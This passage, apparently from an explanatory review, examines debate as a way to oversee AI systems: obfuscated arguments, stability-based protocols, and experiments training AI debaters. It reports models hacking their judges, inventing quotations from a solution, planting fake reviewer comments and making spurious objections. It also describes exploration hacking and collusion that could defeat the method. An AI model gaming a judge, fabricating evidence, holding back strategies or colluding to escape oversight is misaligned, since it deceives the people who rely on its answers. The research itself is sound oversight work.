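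- No number from 2 to 46 divides 8,633.
- No number from 47 to 92 divides 8,633.

If both claims were true, she would be right. Bob knows that one of them is false but not which, so he has to guess. If he picks the second, Alice splits it into 47 to 69 and 70 to 92, and he has to guess again. Only one of the 91 numbers, 89, divides 8,633, so if Bob guesses wrong at any point, the debate ends on a number that doesn't, and the judge sides with Alice.

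With numbers this small, Bob could try all 91 divisions. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge, for which blind guessing would be hopeless. Bob's argument would be a proof that the quick test is reliable, and Alice could reply that the proof contains an error she can't locate. The judge would then hear two long arguments, and each debater would object to the other's argument as a whole without identifying a faulty step. All of Bob's steps would pass a check, and so would almost all of Alice's.

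Barnes and Christiano don't think that this example would actually defeat debate. Bob might persuade the judge that finding an error in a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number, so Alice's failure to find one counts against her. They worry more about cases where the two arguments look alike, and they give a general recipe for producing them. To defend a false claim *F*, a debater picks a statement *A* that neither side can settle and argues:

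- *A* is true.
- If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

If *A* is false, the first step is wrong. If *A* is true, the second step is wrong, because *F* is false. So exactly one step is wrong, and nobody knows which. The debater can then defend each step in a similar way, using another statement that nobody can settle. If the debater does this correctly, there is one wrong step among four, then one among eight, and after ten rounds one among 1,024. A judge who checks 50 of those at random has about a 5% chance of finding it.

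The debater chooses claims that sound like the natural next step. Each claim would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. Honest arguments did not look obviously different from these. Two examples that they had written out less than halfway already had about 30 steps each. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favor the honest side on a single step, and Barnes and Christiano considered that requirement unreasonable.

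The breakfast plan could easily lead to the same situation without anyone trying to deceive. Suppose the plan needs 40 assumptions to hold, and each has an independent 98% chance of being true. The chance that all 40 hold is about 45%. An honest critic who says that something is probably wrong is right, but every assumption the judge examines will look fine.

### Why the story debates mostly escaped it

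Obfuscated arguments were rarely a problem in the New York debates. Michael and colleagues labeled only one of the 24 wrongly judged debates as difficult to follow even for an attentive judge. They point out that the OpenAI debates had a fixed structure, no quoted evidence and no interaction with the judge, and that OpenAI used tricky questions to look for the limits of debate.

Quotable evidence is a better explanation than the lack of interaction. A claim about what Pashkov did with an invoice can be checked against a line in the story, and once the judge has read that line, the claim doesn't need to be broken down further. In physics, each explanation relies on another concept that the judge may not understand. The lack of interaction is unlikely to be the main reason, because only OpenAI's later, structured debates lacked it. The earlier ones allowed questions from the judge and still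 failed.

The other reason is that an obfuscated argument needs intermediate claims that neither debater can settle, and a short story contains few of those. Both New York debaters had read the whole text and could search it for any word. If one said that a character had never been to Cuba, the other could check. Quotes help the judge, and the small, closed body of evidence helps the honest debater find the flaw. A larger body of evidence would weaken this protection even if every quote could still be verified. Two AI systems arguing over millions of documents might both know that a conclusion is wrong without knowing which document disproves it.

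The explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody has had the same debaters argue about both kinds of question. The OpenAI team was also looking for ways to break debate and included some of the people who designed it, whereas the New York students may never have thought of the strategy. In 2025 Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the original proposal, commented that later experiments were too underpowered to detect the problem. Barnes suggested that her honest debaters might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

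### Protocols that reject fragile arguments

Two theoretical papers propose rules that would stop obfuscated arguments from winning. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer ask Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, states an answer, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely it is to be true. The debate then repeats these steps:

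1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into smaller ones that would support it.
2. Bob estimates how likely these are to be true, including how their truth might be linked.
3. Alice earns a reward if these new estimates are inconsistent with his earlier one in the direction she named, and pays a penalty if they point the other way.
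4. She picks one of the smaller claims, and the debate continues with that claim.

In the last round, a person judges the claim that remains, and Alice's reward depends on how far Bob's estimate was from that judgment.

Suppose Alice supports a false answer with ten claims, one of which is wrong, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one of the ten is false. This fits his earlier view that the whole answer is false, so Alice gains nothing by disputing that view. Whichever claim she picks is probably true, in which case his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again among ten smaller claims, the error shrinks to about one point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing by lying, even though Bob never finds the mistake.

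A dishonest Bob could say exactly the same about a true answer. If all ten claims are correct and the answer needs every one of them, he can again claim that one is false and be off by only ten points on each. This is why an honest Alice needs an argument that does not collapse when a single claim fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each supporting answer has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong,

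probability that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρε*

The smaller *ρ* is, the sturdier the argument. If a conclusion needs all of its 40 assumptions, then making one of them false at random always overturns the conclusion, even though each assumption has only a 1-in-40 chance of being the false one. In that case, *ρ* is 40.

If Alice has no stable argument, she loses even when she is right, but Bob can still defeat her on average when she is wrong, so the protocol becomes less useful but does not reward false answers. Bob needs only somewhat more computing power than Alice if each step has few claims. The bound on his work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims per step. That factor is 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten. In July 2026, the researchers corrected an error in the paper's main theorem that came from how an earlier version defined stability.

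The guarantee covers only average performance over a set of questions, and it requires Bob to adapt to whatever strategy Alice has settled on. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both limitations with a simpler protocol. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. If Bob shows that the argument is more fragile than an agreed limit allows, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that claim until a person judges the last one.

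In one of their examples, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 don't really support it, so a paper that Bob picks at random from the 66 exposes her at least a quarter of the time. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one bad paper would change the result. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so the rules let him reject the argument as too fragile.

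The chance of catching a false answer in one debate with *d* levels is at least 1/*ρᵈ*. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, that is at least 1 in 64, and just under 300 repeated debates would catch the error with 99% probability. If each step of such an argument had 99 papers or claims, checking everything at the bottom would mean checking 970,299 items. For a conclusion that needs every one of 40 claims at each of three levels, *ρᵈ* is 40³, or 64,000. This equals the number of items at the bottom, so debate would save nothing over checking them all.

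Under this protocol, each side does best by following the rules honestly, whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every question. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better for arguments of this kind if it can only ask people questions and receive their answers, so the stability condition does not come only from this protocol's design. They suggest that overcoming this limit might require knowing how people arrive at their judgments, as one can know how a program works by reading its code, and they consider that implausible.

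For the breakfast plan, stability means replacing a long chain of assumptions with a few, each supported by several kinds of evidence. Suppose the plan needs only five things to be true, including that the two groups of schools were similar beforehand. Earlier exam results, family incomes, staff turnover and inspection reports could all support that point, so one bad source would not overturn it. If the evidence for each of the five points were as sturdy as in the example with 66 papers, one debate would have at least a 1/5 × 1/4, or 1 in 20, chance of catching a false answer.

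But the evidence may be less independent than it looks. If all four measures come from the same faulty database, they fail together. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary written before the correction, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say that stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence, but they leave open whether judges can tell when evidence is independent. For precise mathematical steps, where one error can invalidate the whole argument, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check.

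In a comment on the summary, Barnes wrote that the protocol does not solve the examples in her original post, which were honest arguments that were large and fragile. The protocol rejects such arguments along with the dishonest ones. She also noted that models may know things for which there is no argument a person could understand. Both protocols assume that the honest debater can give such an argument and answer every claim in it, so neither helps with knowledge that cannot be quoted. They also rely on people judging the final claims correctly, which judge hacking could undermine.

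Practical evidence is scarce. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model to play prover and estimator, and the models did not learn to argue truthfully. This is weak evidence against the protocol because the models were tiny by current standards and the researchers trained the estimator directly on correct labels instead of letting it learn from the game. They also used QuALITY, where a stronger model could check the final claims and an answer key showed whether the debates had succeeded.

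### Measuring success without an answer key

Researchers cannot measure a judge's accuracy on questions whose answers nobody knows. Michael said in his talk that the aim is to do better on things "where we don't even know what it means to do a better job". Researchers' confidence has to come from testing judges on questions with known answers and arguing that the unanswered questions are similar in the ways that matter.

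The table compares some of the tasks on the four kinds of help that a QuALITY question provides.

| Task | Right answer among fixed options | Closed body of evidence | Short evidence can settle it | Agreed answer for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY stories | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Physics puzzles | Yes | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Programs and grid puzzles | No, the judge approves or rejects one solution | Mostly | Often, if the solution is wrong | Yes |
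| A research plan | No | No | Sometimes, if the plan is unsound | No |

Success on stories alone is weak evidence that debate can be trusted for research plans, because the two tasks differ in every column of the table. The programming tasks are closer to research plans, since the judge has to assess one proposed solution and a critic can often show briefly that it fails. But a plan is harder to test than a program, so a critic's false objection would also be harder to expose.

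Experimenters could strengthen the argument by removing one kind of help at a time while keeping an answer key. They could have the same people judge story debates with and without verified quotes, or let debaters propose their own answers so that both are sometimes wrong. Michael and colleagues recommend collecting hard questions with known answers from many subjects. Results from one kind of judge may not carry over to another, as Carro and colleagues found with people and a small AI model.

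Some open-ended questions eventually get an answer key. The foundation could fund several plans, including some that the judge rejected, and find out years later which produced results that others could reproduce. If it funded only the plans the judge approved, it would never learn how many good ones the judge had turned down. Jacob Pfau, an alignment researcher, suggested a quicker test in a discussion of the summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving. Debaters argue about whether a textbook proof uses a particular theorem, and the judge cannot see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer another valid proof, so the honest one has to argue about which approach is more natural. This calls for the kind of taste that goes into good research advice, but the answer can still be checked in the textbook.

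Only a few experiments have gone without an answer key. In their 2025 study of moral dilemmas and contested opinions, Carro and colleagues could not compute accuracy because even the debaters had no access to a correct answer. Instead, they measured which arguments persuaded the judge. They compared debates in which both sides wrote at the same time with debates in which one side could read the other's argument first. In the second format, the judge significantly favored whoever spoke last.

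Tests like this can rule out a method of supervision by showing that its judge is unreliable, even when nobody knows the answers. Suppose every question has one right answer, and swapping the order of the speeches changes the verdict on 20% of questions. One of the two verdicts on each of those questions must be wrong, so the judge's accuracy across both orders cannot be above 90%. It could be far lower, and passing the test does not show that the method works, because a judge can give the same wrong answer in both orders.

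The rest of the case has to come from an argument about why debate would favor the truth. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), outlines what such an argument would need if developers used debate to train a highly capable system. Besides debate itself, it lists good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and guarantees that the system explores a wide enough range of strategies during training.

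## From judging finished debates to training AI debaters

The New York judges gave their verdicts on finished debates. Participants learned tactics from feedback, but nobody adjusted the debaters thousands of times to persuade one particular judge. In the 2018 proposal, the purpose of the debate is to train the debaters in this way. The sixth step of the inference therefore assumes that a format in which judges are usually right will also train a model to be right.

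### What happens in the training loop

The details vary between projects, but a typical loop runs as follows:

1. The model receives a question and writes several versions of an answer or speech.
2. A copy of the model replies as the opponent, and the debate continues to its end from each version.
3. The judge reads each debate and gives a verdict, often as a probability.
4. A program turns the verdict into rewards. If one side receives *r*, the other receives 1 − *r*.
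5. The program compares each version's reward with the average for that question and makes the model more likely to write like the above-average versions.
6. The loop starts again with new questions and the changed model.

The judge usually stays the same throughout. Even a short run needs thousands of verdicts, so in practice the judge is a language model.

The judge's random errors largely cancel out in the fifth step, but systematic ones can grow. Suppose a certain confident closing line makes a speech slightly more likely to win, whether or not the answer it defends is right. The model initially uses the line in one speech out of a thousand, and each round of training raises the odds of using it by 10%. After 73 rounds, the line appears in half of all speeches, and after 121 rounds in 99%. Before training, the line could have lowered the judge's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points,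 so a test on finished debates would almost certainly have missed the effect.

Judge hacking is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. An opponent that is also learning could stop it, because once the closing line is common, a debater who exposes it will win more often. This only works if the judge listens to the objection, and the opponent might also find a trick of its own.

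### The first training on hidden stories

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) described an early attempt to train versions of Claude 2 to debate hidden-passage QuALITY questions. Earlier models had often failed to engage with their opponents, so each debater wrote a single speech without seeing the other side's. Each debater's reward was the judge's score for its own answer minus the score for its opponent's, so scores of 2.0 and 0.5 gave rewards of 1.5 and -1.5. The project also trained the judge, using the correct answers to the training questions.

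After 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. These figures average over debaters of different strengths, so the improvement shows that the judge learned to assess debates, not that the debaters became more helpful. The debaters did become more persuasive, but Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between their skill and the judge's accuracy.

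Arnesen and colleagues found such a relationship a year later. They first trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to imitate the New York students' debates and GPT-4's debates from the experiments by Khan and colleagues. For the judge, they trained GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from both projects. Before that training, it had agreed with a consultant 72% of the time.

The debater then practiced against itself. At each of its turns, it wrote two speeches, and the program continued the debate from both and recorded the judge's final confidence in the debater's answer. Training then made the better speech more likely, with a larger adjustment when the difference in confidence was large. Arnesen and colleagues did this twice, adding 7,512 pairs of speeches each time. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. The judge was not trained during this stage, but its accuracy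 rose by four percentage points.

Consultants trained in the same way also became more persuasive, convincing the judge 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge's accuracy did not improve. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The trained consultants seem to have quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches repeated the first. The researchers also tested the speeches on GPT-4o, a judge that had played no part in the training. The correlation between win rates with the two judges was 0.98 for debaters but 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that some of what the consultants had learned worked only on the judge they had trained with.

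This is the closest researchers have come to turning the New York experiment into training, and the result favors debate. But the software still assigned the sides, so the model practiced defending wrong answers as often as right ones. Its debates became more informative. Because it never chose an answer, though, the experiment could not show whether training on verdicts makes a model's own answers more truthful.

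### Mathematics with a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by a team at Google DeepMind, tested this on competition mathematics. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, replaces the human judgments used in RLHF with those of a language model. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, which was kept fixed. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The model being trained started slightly below that and soon overtook it, so the judge was the weaker system for most of the training.

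The judge saw the whole problem, and nobody assigned the debaters answers to defend. One copy of the model, Alice, reasoned privately and then wrote a solution. Another copy, Bob, wrote a critique of up to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes favored Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The team knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress during debate training. For comparison, it also trained Alice without Bob and, separately, with a reward based on the correct answers.

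| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward kept rising |
| Judge who had read Bob's critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy leveled off |

Debate thus recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the accuracy lost by relying on the judge. This gain is small and based on only three runs without Bob and four with him. The team calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak but acknowledged that this is overconfident, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

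The decline after the peak may matter more. When Alice trained with the judge alone, her reward kept rising as her answers got worse. A developer without an answer key sees the reward but not the accuracy, and so would have had no sign that training should stop.

The team tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

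Here *TP* is the number of correct solutions the judge approves, *TN* the number of wrong ones it rejects, *FP* the number of wrong ones it approves, and *FN* the number of correct ones it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The coefficient declined steadily when Alice trained without Bob and stayed stable for much longer when she trained with him.

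The transcripts show some of what went wrong without Bob. Alice learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge or a critic, as if someone had already checked her solution. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, Alice did not develop this habit, but she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

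The timing may overstate Bob's contribution, however, because slower learning alone could delay hacking. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep training stable with two players, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions.

In another experiment, the team used only a fifth of the training problems, which gave Alice fewer chances to learn mathematics that carried over to new problems. Her ability to convince the judge still carried over relatively well. The researchers suggest that a weakness in the judge can be the same on every problem, while a mathematical skill may help with only some, so even a few exploitable problems could affect how the model answers many others.

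### When the critic hacks the judge

Bob could exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team reports that Alice's accuracy collapsed in these runs. They think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters. The word limits prevented it, but they could also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error properly.

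Even with the limits, Bob did not follow his instructions, which in most runs told him to confirm correct solutions and object only to errors that mattered. He often conceded early in training but rarely later, because he received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected Alice's answer. Some of his objections pointed to steps Alice had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

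The blog post compares Bob to a highly motivated defense attorney and accepts that he may lie. Developers would keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so Bob has done his job if Alice learns to write solutions that withstand attack. A New York debate succeeded only if it led the judge to the right answer. Someone who wants to read AI debates and act on them still needs those debates to lead to the right answer, and debates with a critic like Bob might not.

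The team also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Bob then routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge was easily swayed even though it could see the solution. Verified quotes would have exposed these inventions. Letting Alice reply to Bob made the judge more reliable, and Alice became nearly as accurate as she had been with the normal judge and no reply.

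In a further test, the team rewarded Bob for leading the normal judge to the correct verdict, whether or not it favored Alice, and he improved slowly. When the team instead rewarded him for classifying solutions himself, he learned to do it fairly well. The difficulty was therefore in convincing the judge, possibly because its verdicts were noisy or hard to change. The 2018 proposal depends on the truth being easier to defend, but that advantage helps little if the judge doesn't respond to it.

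*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares its findings with those of a concurrent experiment that had a similar design but a less reassuring result. One copy of a model solved mathematics problems, another criticized the solutions, and a weaker model judged them. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to make harsh, spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In longer debates, the critic first agreed with the solution, then denounced it in the final speech, when the solver could no longer reply.

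The solver's accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse because, as in open debate, training depends on how much more often the judge approves right answers than wrong ones. A judge who approves 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones still rewards the solver three times as often for being right as for being wrong.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that approving a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. The damage from harsh critics can therefore be limited as long as correct solutions keep some advantage over wrong ones. That advantage nearly disappears if the critic wins almost every time, as Bob did without a word limit.

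Differences in set-up may explain why the two experiments produced different results on judge hacking. The concurrent experiment used easier problems, most of which the solver could already handle, and made the task harder by limiting the length of its reasoning. The solver's accuracy may have risen despite a poor training signal because it mainly had to recover an ability it already had. The judge could also classify most solutions correctly from the start, so the critic had little to gain from finding real errors and more to gain from persuasion. In the Google DeepMind experiment, by contrast, both copies still had mathematics to learn.

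The critics also differed in how much they could write. A speech in the concurrent experiment could run to several hundred words, while Bob had at most 150. This may be the most important difference, since Bob also hacked the judge when he had no word limit. But nobody has varied critique length, problem difficulty and judge strength separately, so this explanation is a guess.

It is also unclear whether the critic has to learn. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, approximated training by selecting the most successful of many attempts, much as Khan and colleagues had done to make debaters more persuasive. They used programming problems, grid puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. Adding rounds of debate reduced judge hacking, but improving both sides had about the same effect as improving only the solver against a fixed critic. But in the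 Google DeepMind team's preliminary runs, training against a fixed critic was no better than using the judge alone. Long training can optimize a solver further than selection can, and may give it time to discover what a fixed critic always misses.

### How quickly a judge fails

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) studied judge hacking without any debate. Two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, learned to solve grade-school word problems by trying to convince a language-model judge that their answers were correct. The study used eight judges in twelve pairings of model and judge. Even the shortest runs used about 9,600 verdicts, compared with the 154 that the New York team collected on debates between people.

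In the worst pairing, the judge's approval of the small model's answers to new problems rose from 62% to 100% while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. The most reliable judge was harder to exploit. Its approval of the same model's answers rose from 47% to 58%, and accuracy ended where it started, at 33%. None of the twelve pairings clearly improved accuracy. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model improved by 5.4 points, but the smaller one still showed no clear gain. The use of judges therefore explains the lack of progress only for the larger model.

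The answers that fooled the judges looked ordinary. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model worked out each number correctly but added them up to 31, and the judge accepted this. An opponent could point out in one sentence that the sum is 41. If debate can protect a judge during training, it should be able to do so here.

Wang found that a judge 6.3 times as large as its model reached the failure threshold 3.5 times sooner than a judge 4.9 times as large as its model. The threshold was the point at which the judge approved half of the wrong answers that it would have rejected before training. In this comparison, the gap in size did not determine the pace of hacking, though researchers often assume that hacking gets worse as the judge falls further behind the model. The judge that failed sooner was also the smaller of the two and was worse at telling right answers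 from wrong ones.

Across all twelve pairings, judges that were better at this before training ended up approving fewer additional wrong answers (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). This is encouraging because developers may be able to improve a judge even when they cannot close the gap between it and the model. But twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations. Also, all but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they judged, while debate is meant for the opposite case.

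All the judges in these training experiments were language models. The Google DeepMind team argues in a blog post that people cannot judge long tasks fast enough to train a model. The team expects each generation of models to judge the next, while people design the rules of debate and audit the results. In that case, the New York judges' accuracy matters only if a model can reproduce their judgment. Carro and colleagues' experiment gives a reason to doubt that it can, because debate helped people but not most of the model judges.

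### What a training guarantee would need

UK AISI's sketch takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The hypothetical system does AI research in an isolated data center. It works for a fixed period, such as twelve hours, and sends back a research paper, after which the developers reset the data center. The argument makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do much better with any other strategy.
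2. In such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. This share stays small while the system is in use, because training continues.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The Google DeepMind team matched earlier and later versions of Alice and Bob against each other and found that both had largely stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training. This is evidence that they had settled into a stable pattern, but it isn't enough to establish the first claim, because there might still be a better strategy that neither had tried.

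A capable model might also deliberately avoid a winning strategy so that training never reinforces it, which UK AISI calls exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it does not want people to know about. The sketch proposes several ways to detect this, including training Bob further while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she was not holding back. But the researchers do not yet know how to rule out exploration hacking, and they call this a major gap. The Google DeepMind team adds that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try to win, so two copies of a misaligned model could defeat it by colluding.

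The second claim depends on the debate format and on the people whose judgment it uses. The sketch is based on prover-estimator debate, which did not produce truthful arguments in Guan and Hou's small training experiment. The format also lacks cross-examination, so a debater who uses a word in two senses, as in the iceberg argument, might not be caught.

The third and fourth claims concern what happens after the initial training. Suppose the research system takes 1,000 actions in one run and would need 50 harmful ones to sabotage the work. With an error rate of 1%, it would make about ten errors, too few even if every error were harmful. With a rate of 5%, it would make about 50, which could be enough. UK AISI assumes that every error is harmful because nobody can tell in advance where the judge will fail. The argument also requires that errors do not accumulate between runs, so the developers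 reset the data center.

| What the guarantee needs | What the human debates contribute |
|---|---|
| The debaters find the best strategies and do not hold any back | No direct evidence, since nobody trained the students to an equilibrium |
| Obfuscated arguments do not win | Some reassurance for stories, but the OpenAI physics debates point the other way |
| Small changes in the judge's answers do not overturn the conclusion | No evidence |
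| People make few systematic errors as judges | Direct evidence, but for practiced judges and questions about stories |
| A model can imitate those people accurately | Verdicts that a model can learn from, as Arnesen and colleagues' judge did |
| The system stays honest while in use | No evidence |
| A small number of errors cannot cause serious harm | No evidence |

The human results thus bear mainly on one assumption, that people's systematic errors are limited. UK AISI lists trial debates as a source of evidence for this assumption. Researchers could compare verdicts with the truth in subjects where they can check the answers, but the results might not carry over to other subjects. Nobody knows how low the systematic error must be, either. UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument, and says the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques.

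In the New York debates, 16% of verdicts were wrong, but a model trained on such verdicts might be wrong much less often, or much more often. Each debate had one judge, so the 16% combines chance mistakes, which training would average out, with mistakes that judges share, which training could amplify. The figure therefore can't simply be used as the error rate in this argument.

A more direct test would be to save copies of the debaters at several stages of training and have people judge debates from each stage. If people became less accurate as training went on, the debaters would have learned tactics that mislead human judges as well as model judges. Khan and colleagues had people judge debaters of different strengths, but had not trained any of them to win. The projects that did train debaters measured the results with model judges and answer keys.
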